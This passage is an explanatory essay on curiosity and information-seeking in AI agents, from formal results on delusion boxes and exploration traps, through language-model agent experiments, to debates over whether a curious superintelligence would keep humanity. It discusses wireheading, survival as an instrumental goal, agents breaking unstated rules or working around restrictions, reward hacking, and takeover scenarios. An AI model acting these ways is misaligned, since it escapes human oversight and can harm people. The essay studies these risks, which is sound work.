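That seems too strong. The driver falls for the box because its goal is to *see* the town. A driver whose goal is to *be* in the town can work out that reprogramming the box would not get it there. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to Ring and Orseau, proposes utility functions of this kind, which score the state of the world as the agent models it, not the agent's observations. The agent then needs an accurate model, but an agent without one has more basic problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, in the reply's example. The 2011 agent is not fully protected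 from self-deception either, since Orseau accepts that one could call its addiction to noise a form of self-delusion.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box now only needs to keep its program intact, since the box supplies the reward. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is survival. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because it can't learn without it, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it. Survival is an instrumental goal for this agent, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict, and the threat of death makes it somewhat more timid.

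### How exploration destroys an agent

An agent can avoid only the dangers it foresees, and it may have to explore to find out what is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result about this for reward-seeking agents.

Their result concerns a standard of performance called asymptotic optimality. The strong form requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak form requires only that the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. Both forms allow for mistakes, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would earn more reward.

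Suppose an agent has pulled a red lever a thousand times and nothing good has happened. Some computable environment would have produced the same history but gives the maximum reward forever after pull 1,001. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent can't permanently stop trying the lever. The same reasoning applies after any number of pulls, and to any other plan that a computer could follow. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. The lemma assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

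Now suppose one of the levers destroys the agent 1% of the time. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Because it will always pull the lever again if it can, its chance of surviving forever is zero unless the lever, and every other recurring opportunity for self-destruction, eventually goes out of reach. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker version, in which such opportunities may still come up, but not regularly.

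The theorem does not cover Orseau's agents, which don't seek reward, but it does cover agents that use their way of exploring. BayesExp, for example, normally maximises reward, but seeks information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues show that both end up destroyed or incapacitated, as does a version of Thompson sampling for general environments.

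AIXI avoids this because it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from the 2020 paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance the moment never comes. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. An information-seeking agent would keep trying, because it has nothing to learn from the action that always gives 0.5.

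### Leaving exploration to someone else

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. The rest of the time it maximises reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

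In one experiment, Mentee moved through a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee gave the mentor control on about 7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more reward than the mentor, and more than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

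Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the proofs do not guarantee that the agent is safe overall. If its beliefs are wrong, it can still enter a trap while pursuing reward. The 2020 paper also reviews other remedies, such as practising in a simulator, copying an expert, penalising risk and taking only actions that the agent can probably undo.

Michael Cohen discussed the result with readers under a post titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One reader asked why designers shouldn't drop asymptotic optimality and have the agent maximise expected reward under its beliefs, as AIXI does. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs, so its balance between learning and safety may not be the right one. Another reader objected that nobody needs to prepare for every computable universe, including those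 where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Cohen agreed that we can be fairly sure the laws won't change, but argued that an agent with more realistic uncertainty still has to choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

The second objection limits the theorem. If an agent's designers could rule out most environments, it would have far fewer actions to keep trying. But in an unfamiliar place, the designers may not know which environments to rule out.

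### What a curious agent has reason to protect

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that an information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the interview, Orseau describes a trap where every observation would be the same whatever the agent did. The agent could predict everything there perfectly, but it assigns no value to entering because it would have nothing more to learn.

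An agent whose only goal is knowledge will still risk being destroyed if the expected information is high enough. Suppose the agent can learn 100 bits from the world outside a sealed room and 10 more by going in first, but the room may destroy it before it learns anything. If the risk is 5%, the agent goes in, because it expects to learn 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 bits. It would stay out only if the risk were above 1/11, or about 9%. If the same accident would also kill everyone in the building, the calculation would change only by the information the agent could have got from them.

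The agent has a reason to preserve a source of data only while it can learn more by keeping it intact than by destroying it. Suppose it has 100 turns with the bent coin, and melting the coin would give it 1 bit about the metal. If it melted the coin at once, it would lose the 2.7 bits it could get from flipping. Its best plan is to flip the coin 99 times and melt it on the last turn, when another flip would provide only 0.007 bits. A coin collector, by contrast, would keep the coin however well they knew its bias. This difference matters for proposals to make an AI safe by making it maximally curious.

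In practice, an agent would have to guess how much it can still learn from a source. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies this problem for a learner that looks for ever shorter descriptions of its data. It proves that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. A learner that relied on this rule would abandon a source after going long enough without a breakthrough, even if there was still something to learn from it.

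## Language-model agents: what they look up and what they ask

Agents built on language models can take on new tasks from a written description, so they are a good way to test whether trained systems have a general preference for useful data. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents often asked for facts that a task depended on. They also missed many such facts, and sometimes ignored useful data they had already seen.

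### How a language-model agent gets data

A language model reads a text, called its context, and writes a continuation. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program called a harness or scaffold. The model writes a request, such as a web search, a command to open a file or a question to the user. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing its next request. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) describes this loop as action, observation, reasoning and next action.

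Each lookup or question takes time and computing power, and a question also interrupts someone. A standard agent has no component that calculates whether the answer is worth it. The model writes whichever request its training and instructions make likely, so any preference for useful data has to come from them.

### Twenty questions

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested how well language models play 20 Questions. One model knew the identity of an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and another had up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find out what it was. BED-LLM chooses each question as follows:

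1. The model lists possible targets and discards any that conflict with the answers so far.
2. It writes a set of candidate questions.
3. For each possible target, it estimates the probability of each answer. A program uses these estimates to calculate every question's information gain about the target.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.

In an example with illustrative numbers, the target is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and only 0.17 bits would remain if the questioner knew who the man was, so the information gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain, because most people wouldn't know this even about a man they could name. The information gain is therefore only 0.01 bits. Like the noisy television,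 the answer is hard to predict but provides almost no useful information.

The researchers tried six models on three sets of 100 targets. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the success rates were:

| How the questioner chose its next question | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model wrote one question unaided | 30% |
| The model picked the candidate it judged most informative | 39% |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 58% |
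| Highest information gain about the target | 71% |

Information gain did best in all 18. The models' own judgement did much worse, although the formula used probabilities from the same models. The models had the information needed to find a good question but used it poorly when choosing. All six models date from 2024, so current ones may choose better.

Choosing questions by entropy worked fairly well because most sensible questions about an animal have clear answers. In a second test, the questioner had five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films, and choosing by entropy was no better than letting the model write its own questions. A user's answer to a question about ice cream flavours, for example, is hard to predict but gives no information about their taste in films.

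As in active learning, people wrote the scores, so the results don't show that language models prefer useful questions.

### Asking for the missing fact

Other experiments let the agent decide whether to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two facts from each task's instructions and ran agents on what was left. They called a fact "outcome-critical" if agents always failed without it, and "benign" if agents reliably succeeded anyway. The resulting 285 tasks include some that fell between these two groups. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the missing facts.

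The labels roughly track the value of each fact. In one set of tasks, with three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of those with an outcome-critical gap when it couldn't ask questions and 70% when it could. For benign gaps, the figures were 90% and 100%.

An agent that asked only when the answer was valuable would ask far more often about outcome-critical facts than about benign ones, which hardly matter. In a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of trials when the missing fact was outcome-critical and in 58% when it was benign. When it had to write a plan first, it asked in 77% of outcome-critical trials and 88% of benign ones. This reversal may be due to chance, because there were only 15 benign office tasks.

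Agents also asked less when asking would burden the user more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help, but 124 when they described a very busy one. It averaged 0.99 questions per trial for outcome-critical facts with the waiting user, and 0.22 for benign facts with the busy user. Both differences are in the direction that value of information predicts. But the instructions also told agents that information might be missing and that they should ask for it, and the busy-user version told them to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Some of this pattern may therefore come from agents following instructions.

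The same models can ask much less often in a different set-up. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used incomplete office tasks from the same collection, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when they could already have acted on a wrong guess.

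*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with newer models, took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or rules either ambiguous or missing. It ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses (the programs around the model), for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of incomplete tasks on average with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth. How often an agent asks therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

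These agents seem to have asked mainly about gaps that stopped them from finishing. When the goal was removed, the share of tasks they completed fell from 77% to 14%, and the published estimates imply that they asked in at least 24% of these runs. When a rule was missing, such as a ban on using secret material, they still completed 78% of the tasks but kept to the rule in only 5% of runs. The estimates imply that they asked in at most about a tenth of these runs.

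The missing-rules test is harsh because the agent may have had no sign that a rule existed. But an agent that aims only to finish the task as written has no use for an unstated rule, just as the driver had no reason to check the road for beetles' nests.

Agents can also fail to ask for missing information that does affect the result. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes failures in which agents made a final choice, such as which box to use, without asking for the sorting rule they lacked.

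Training can make questions more selective. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model trained to clarify software tasks by asking relevant questions that the user could answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking fewer questions, an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1. But the researchers chose to train for relevance, so the result doesn't show that training on the task alone would have the same effect.

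### Useful surprises that agents pass over

An agent might find valuable data that it wasn't looking for. Engländer and colleagues tested this by placing complete task solutions where agents were likely to come across them. These solutions were unexpected and about as useful as data can be.

In one set of everyday computer tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a help page for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%. In a set of command-line tasks, three models saw a solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in 37% to 50%.

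To check whether the agents suspected a trap, the researchers had another language model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution. It found no case of an agent rejecting the solution as a trap. In most cases, the agents never mentioned the solution. They could understand it, since they succeeded much more often when the researchers put it in the user's instructions.

Giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason raised its use of the solution file from 11% to 37% in the typed-command tasks. In a set of programming tasks, adding a file-editing tool improved overall success but made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen. The three models are well behind the current best models, which may do better.

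Engländer and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem. Developers often train agents on examples in which every result fits the plan, so they learn to look for particular facts and act on those, but not to notice others. Three attempts to correct this with further training failed. These agents were not drawn to surprising data, and they were drawn to useful data only when they were already looking for it.

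Irrelevant data can still waste an agent's time. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents had access to tools that led to the wrong sources. Agents used an average of 181,000 tokens when the instructions were ambiguous about the context, such as which source to use, and 107,000 when the instructions were complete. The researchers think agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare sources. If so, the agents read irrelevant data because they couldn't tell which source was relevant, not because they found it interesting.

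### Settling too early

Language models may also explore less than people. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. People gradually explored and learned to make different potions. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly.

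Repeating a recipe isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player who knows one recipe gains nothing by learning another if the objective is to brew some potion on every turn. The extra recipes became useful only in an unannounced test at the end. People may have treated broad knowledge as a hedge, or simply enjoyed learning.

Settling early is harder to justify when the objective is to get the best result. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks too.

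Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, studied 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' posts became less varied over several weeks. In interviews and a survey, the owners of agents that stayed original tended to value novelty and give their agents fresh material. The study is about what agents write, not which data they seek, but it suggests that much of their novelty comes from people.

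### What would count as investigation?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" instead of curiously. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while the agent works. Developers can make the model's output more random, have it try several answers or add documents to its context. These methods change what the model writes, but not the function that turns a context into predictions.

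For an agent to count as curious, they argue, it would have to do four things:

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions during the task, using what it observes
- choose actions for how much they are likely to improve its predictions
- retain the improvement after the observations have left its context.

In open-ended work, it would also have to decide for itself what to investigate.

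An agent studying a new material could just sample, writing down many hypotheses and testing them in an arbitrary order. To investigate instead, it would work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the most informative experiment, and use the result to choose the next one.

The paper reports no new experiments. It relies on the published designs of existing systems and the finding by Engländer and colleagues that agents ignore what they discover. One objection is that a model's predictions improve as its context fills, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but not the third or fourth. They also accept that a model might contain an unidentified predictive component, in which case they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

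Their third condition for curiosity excludes agents that choose actions only to complete a task. A driver who reads the bridge report just to reach the town would not count as curious. An agent can therefore lack curiosity in this sense and still be very good at finding useful data, while a curious agent might study something irrelevant to its task. BED-LLM arguably meets the first three conditions, because it predicts answers, updates its list of targets and asks the question expected to provide the most information.

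### When a means becomes an end

Amayuelas and colleagues describe two methods that reward language models for novelty while training them to reason. Curiosity-Driven Exploration gives a model a bonus when its answer has high perplexity, meaning that the wording is surprising given the model's own predictions. CoVo combines a similar bonus with a reward for consistent reasoning. Amayuelas and colleagues object that both bonuses measure the model's output rather than what it learns about its environment.

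A model can earn either bonus without looking anything up, so any lasting preference a bonus leaves might be for unusual reasoning or phrasing rather than unusual data. Researchers could check by training two copies of a model, one with a bonus and one without, and comparing which data they seek after the bonus ends.

The general concern is that a system might come to pursue a means for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it. In their simple example, even a slight mixture makes the trained system perform very badly on the true objective.

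Rewarding an agent for reading can lead it to keep reading instead of answering. Suppose a research assistant earns 1 point for a correct answer within 50 steps, and its designer adds 0.01 points for every document it reads, because reading usually helps. The assistant has 1,000 steps, but the task ends when it answers. If it reads three documents and then answers correctly, it earns 1.03 points. If it reads a document at every step and never answers, it earns 10 points.

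An agent rewarded only for its task might also come to seek data as an end in itself. If it always searched before answering in training, it might keep searching even when its instructions contain the answer. This could be just a habit. The evidence that the agent treats data as an end would be stronger if it gave up reward to get data it couldn't use, and found new ways to get that data when the usual way was blocked.

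Developers, including Anthropic, reported in 2026 that agents sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. This behavior is consistent with agents seeking information because it helps with their task, but it could have other causes.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would offer an agent two sources that take equal effort to consult, one useful but fairly predictable and the other novel but useless. The experimenter would then change the agent's objective and see whether its choice changed too.

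The route choice can serve as an example. The agent reads the payoffs in its instructions and may open one file before it acts, at a cost of 0.1 points. One file is the perfect bridge report, with an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the other is the insect survey, with 20 bits. The experimenter gives the agent one of three objectives:

- **Town:** The payoffs are the original ones, so the bridge report is worth 0.6 points and the survey nothing.
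- **Insects:** The agent earns a point for each insect fact it reports correctly, so the survey is worth 10 points and the bridge report nothing.
- **Town, with a poor short route:** The short route pays only 5 points even when the bridge is open. The long route pays 6, so it is always better and neither file is worth anything.

Different explanations of the agent's behaviour predict different choices:

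| What drives the choice | Town | Insects | Town, with a poor short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the data | Bridge report | Survey | Neither |
| Novelty | Survey | Survey | Survey |
| Similarity to the topic of the task | Bridge report | Survey | Bridge report |
| Habit of opening files | Either | Either | Either |

The third objective is needed because a language model might choose whichever file sounds relevant. Such an agent would appear to choose files by the value of their information under the first two objectives, but would pay for a useless bridge report under the third.

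The experimenter could also raise the price of the bridge report. An agent that chose by value would stop buying it once the price exceeded 0.6 points. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a related test for curiosity, in which the agent chooses among actions that are about equally useful for its task. A curious agent should prefer the most informative action, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove its curiosity signal.

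Several details could spoil the result. The instructions shouldn't tell the agent to look for missing information, and the order and length of the files should vary at random. The experimenter should check that the agent knows which route is best after each possible report, because otherwise a wrong choice of file might come from an arithmetic error. The test should also use several harnesses, because they affected the results so much in AM-Bench.

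A model may recognise such a short puzzle from textbooks and give the textbook answer. The choice would therefore be more revealing as a small part of a long task in which the agent came across both files.

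## The argument that an AI would keep humans because they are interesting

Some people expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, to keep humanity alive because it would want to learn from people. This argument treats humanity as a source of data. Whether it works therefore depends on the same things as the driver's choice between reports: the agent's objective, how much the data would help with it, and the resources needed to maintain the source.

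The argument has two forms. In one, designers make curiosity the AI's objective. In the other, the AI has an unrelated objective, such as making paperclips, and studies people because what it learns might help it achieve that objective.

### Curiosity as the objective

Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. Its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe", as Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. The design magazine Dezeen found almost the same words on the company's website.

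Musk also presented the mission as a safety plan. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Musk thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

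He has repeated the argument since. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, transcribed by Cockatoo, he predicted that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would support people to see how they develop, according to *Musk's Latest Interview*, a Chinese transcript on the technology site TMTPost. But he also said in that conversation that an AI millions of times more intelligent than people would probably not care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle.

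Musk gave a fuller version of the argument in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, since an AI might be able to turn them into something more interesting. Musk replied that people are at least more interesting than rocks. He said that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, which would all be much the same, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity.

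The comparison with rocks doesn't answer Patel, because a superintelligence would have more to choose from than people and rocks. Musk's other reply is better because it compares what the AI would gain with what it would lose. He also accepted that xAI's model, Grok, might not follow the mission. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, observes that Musk seems fairly unconcerned about human survival as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

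### What a curious AI might do with people

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

The AI might also lose interest. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes made colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. The formal knowledge-seeking agents would behave similarly, because they have reason to keep a source of information intact only while doing so teaches them more than destroying it would.

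Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience and run simulations of them. Most of the simulations would be crude, like the citizens in the game SimCity. Eventually it would move on and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

Curiosity also doesn't determine what an AI would find interesting. An equally curious linguist and geologist would collect different data in the same village. Alexander imagines an AI that finds the growth of fingerprints the most complex thing about people, while it finds their food culture the least complex. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. To rule this out, the designers would have to specify which facts about people are interesting and how much each one counts.

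An AI that was curious about whole human lives, as a good biographer is, would need a detailed set of human preferences about what is worth knowing. Specifying those preferences might be no easier than specifying a morality, which Musk's plan was meant to avoid. In remarks that Alexander quotes, Musk preferred curiosity to programming an AI with morality because "you have to ask whose morality".

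Even if curiosity were defined precisely, training might not teach an AI to pursue it as defined. Alexander imagines an AI that is rewarded for actions that look curious, and that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It would pass every test of curiosity, but it might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system is the easiest to know completely. Or it might have learned to want complexity in a sense that ranks random noise above people, much as some of the game-playing agents favored the television. Scoring information gain removes the noise problem only if the AI learns to pursue that score.

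Alexander would rather train AI systems to follow orders, because someone could then order a system to be curious and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people. They could not undo the decision if they had started by making the system maximally curious.

### Humanity as training data

The second form of the argument doesn't need a curious AI. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a blog post that labels itself speculative and asks for criticism, claims that superintelligences with almost any goal would preserve humanity. It describes learning as compression, in which an agent replaces a mass of observations with a shorter set of patterns. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

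1. An agent with almost any objective does better with a more accurate model of the world.
2. An agent makes its model more accurate by finding patterns in complex data.
3. Simulations contain no new patterns, because they only work out what the agent already knows.
4. Humanity is the largest known source of complex data from outside a simulation.
5. Data from humanity would therefore help almost any agent with its objective.
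6. Destroying humanity would cut off that data.
7. Almost any superintelligence that is safe from humanity would therefore preserve it.

The main gap is between steps 4 and 5. Through step 4, "complex" describes the data, but in step 5 it means "useful for the objective", and nothing in the earlier steps supports the change. The insect survey was the more complex of the driver's two accurate reports, but the driver had no use for it. Step 1 is true only of a model of the parts of the world that affect the agent's objective. A paperclip maker would benefit from knowing more about steel, but probably not from knowing more about opera.

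The post does offer a reason for even a paperclip maximiser to keep humans. As it spreads through the universe, it might meet a rival superintelligence that wants to turn everything into screwdrivers. Some pattern in human civilisation might help it win, however small the chance, so it would be sabotaging itself by destroying humanity.

This means that any fact about people might bear on making paperclips. But so might facts about beetles or the storms on Jupiter, and a small chance of being useful justifies spending only a few resources. Like the waiter's extra labels, the data would be a hedge against unknown needs. Step 7 therefore needs the further premise that keeping people is worth more to the agent than the resources it takes, after allowing for ways to get the same data with fewer resources.

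### Incompressible people

Tom Dekan's *AI Needs Us?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It assumes that a superintelligence wants to learn as much as possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Dekan suggests that the shortest complete description of a human life may be about as long as a full record of that life, in which case no simulation could replace the original.

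Chaos makes prediction even harder. Dekan cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculations that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision would require accounting for the gravity of a person standing by the table, and predicting the 56th would require accounting for every particle in the universe. Human societies may be as sensitive to small disturbances, in which case an AI would have to watch them to find out what they do.

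In the complexity-preservation post, people are valuable because they still contain patterns for an AI to compress, whereas in Dekan's post they are valuable because an AI *can't* compress them. But random noise is about as incompressible as data gets, so by Dekan's measure the radio static is more valuable than most human diaries of the same length, even though it doesn't help predict anything else.

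Chaos has a similar drawback. If each collision makes an error in a ball's direction ten times larger, an agent that measures the first shot ten times more precisely can predict only one more collision. Dekan is right that the agent has to watch the table to learn where the balls end up, but it can't learn from this game how the next one will end.

One commenter replied that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them. By Dekan's reasoning, a superintelligence would build ever larger computers to do this, and might use the atoms in people to build them. Dekan answered that to become superintelligent, an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things, so it would choose people over pi. This answer assumes that the AI values complexity for its own sake, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't.

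Dekan's more practical point is that a rough model of humanity might miss something important. An AI might, for example, predict the world economy well until a small invention or cultural shift made its forecasts wrong. This is a good reason for an AI to watch people while its plans depend on them. But an AI that got rid of people would no longer have a human economy to forecast. Much of the data's value comes from people's ability to affect the outcome, so that value can't by itself be a reason to keep them around.

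### Copies and better sources

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a general reply. In its example, an AI that loves symmetry could rearrange the atoms in people into much more symmetrical things, so it would be a mistake to expect it to protect people because they are symmetrical from left to right and make a lot of car wheels. According to the supplement, the same mistake underlies xAI's plan and an earlier idea of Schmidhuber's, that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying.

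The same argument applies to advice and variety. According to *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, a superintelligence that wanted diverse perspectives could design many AI minds that would differ from each other more than people do and use less energy. One of Dekan's commenters similarly argued that nothing that already exists was optimised to be interesting, so something built for that purpose would be more interesting.

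Other AIs might also be more relevant to the paperclip maximiser than humans are. Its rival would be a superintelligence, which it could learn about by studying its own design and building test opponents. People could still help it understand the kind of civilisation that produces a superintelligence, but they all come from one civilisation, so it would learn little about how civilisations differ by watching more of them.

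Suppose the agent wants to predict the average of some trait in an alien civilisation, and the trait varies as much between civilisations as between people within one. If both variances are 1 and the agent uses the average of n people as its guess, the variance of its error is 2 + 1/n. The 2 comes from chance differences between the human and alien civilisations. With 1,000 people the variance is 2.001, and with a million it is 2.000001. Data from a second civilisation would improve the prediction far more than data from another billion people.

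One reply from defenders of the argument is that an AI that simulated people would still need data from real people to check the simulation against. A weather model can have errors that nobody notices until the weather turns out differently, and a simulation of people could have similar errors.

The argument doesn't show how long the AI would need humans. If a simulation passes 1,000 independent checks without an error, the AI can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, and the AI learns less from each further check. It could also do much of the checking against records, by building the simulation from part of the record and testing it on the rest. It would need living people mainly for situations that have never occurred. Another of Dekan's commenters concluded that an AI that had calibrated its simulations would no longer need humans.

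Dekan also raises a moral problem with simulations, taken from the novelist Iain M. Banks. People simulated accurately enough might be conscious, so switching off the simulation would kill them. But this would deter only an AI that cared about such deaths, and such an AI would already have a reason to spare real people.

Another reply is that an AI would spoil its data by interfering with people. An AI that wrote everybody's newspapers would learn little about what people would have thought without them. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* compares this to training a language model on text that an earlier model wrote. The post concludes that a superintelligence might hide its existence, expand elsewhere and leave Earth untouched.

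That would follow if the AI only wanted to know how undisturbed people behave. To find out what *causes* their behaviour, it would often learn more by running experiments, as human scientists do. An AI interested in both could leave some people alone and experiment on others, as in Alexander's example of a control group.

The post's claim that simulation is "sterile" is also too strong. Simulated chess games contain no new facts about the outside world, but DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the strongest chess programs of its day after training only on games against itself. Working out the consequences of what one already knows can be as useful as a new observation. The post is right that an AI could never learn what lives near another star by playing chess.

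### How much the next person adds

The simplest thing to learn about a population is what share of it has some trait. If the true share is near one half, the standard error of an estimate from n people, a measure of its typical error, is

√(0.25 / n)

For a share near 50%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 people and 0.05 with a million. If the agent's loss is the squared error, one more person lowers the expected loss by about 0.25/n², which is a million times less after a million people than after a thousand. An agent that has to act on the estimate may stop benefiting from more data even earlier. If it needs to know only whether the share is above 40%, a sample of 1,000 that comes out at 50% leaves almost no doubt.

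An agent could ask many questions about people, and it would start with few answers to each. But it has reason to ask the most useful questions first, so it should expect later ones to be less useful. One person can also answer thousands of questions, so the number of questions does not determine how many people the agent needs.

The answers can go out of date. If the share drifts by about a percentage point a year, even a perfect census would be off by about a point a year later, and the agent would need living people to sample again. This is the strongest support for Musk's idea that an AI would want to see where humanity goes. But a new sample of 10,000 people each year would keep the standard error at half a percentage point, so the agent would not need the other eight billion.

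Rare outliers are harder to replace. If one person in a million has some crucial trait, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of including anyone with it, and a sample of a million has a 63% chance. Dekan argues that such cases often decide what happens in complex systems.

How quickly returns diminish then depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how common very large values are. Suppose the agent is looking for ideas and can use only the best one. If the value of people's ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. If the tail is heavier, so that the chance of an idea worth at least x falls only as 1/x², the best of a million is typically worth about 32 times as much as the best of 1,000. An extra person still adds less to a group of a million than to a group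 of 1,000, but only about 32 times less. With an even heavier tail, returns might not diminish at all.

Diminishing returns don't refute the argument if the distribution of people's usefulness to the agent has a heavy enough tail. A heavy tail in strangeness isn't enough, because the most unusual person alive may have no ideas that help an agent make paperclips. An agent could also look for outliers among minds of its own design, where it could search faster and in more promising directions.

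An agent that is unsure what information it will need later also has some reason to keep humans, because extinction is permanent and would leave no one to ask. The agent would give up some resources to keep that option, but a complete record or a small preserved population might give it most of the same protection.

### The price of leaving Earth alone

Musk is probably right that an AI could spare humanity using few resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an agent that captured all the rest would give up less than a billionth of the energy available to it, and an even smaller share if it used many stars.

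By comparison, suppose that in the story of the rival there is a one in a million chance that knowledge from people would decide a contest over half of everything the paperclip maximiser could use. The knowledge is then worth one part in two million of the total, which is 1,100 times as much as the sunlight it would give up. If people were the only source of that knowledge, the agent should keep them.

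But the agent should count only what living people add to its other sources. If records, simulations and designed minds could supply 99% of the value, living people would add one part in 200 million and still be worth their sunlight, but at 99.95% they would add only one part in four billion, which would not be enough. If the original chance were one in a billion instead of one in a million, people would not be worth their sunlight even at 99%. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so the argument can't support the post's conclusion that superintelligences would preserve humanity "in almost all cases".

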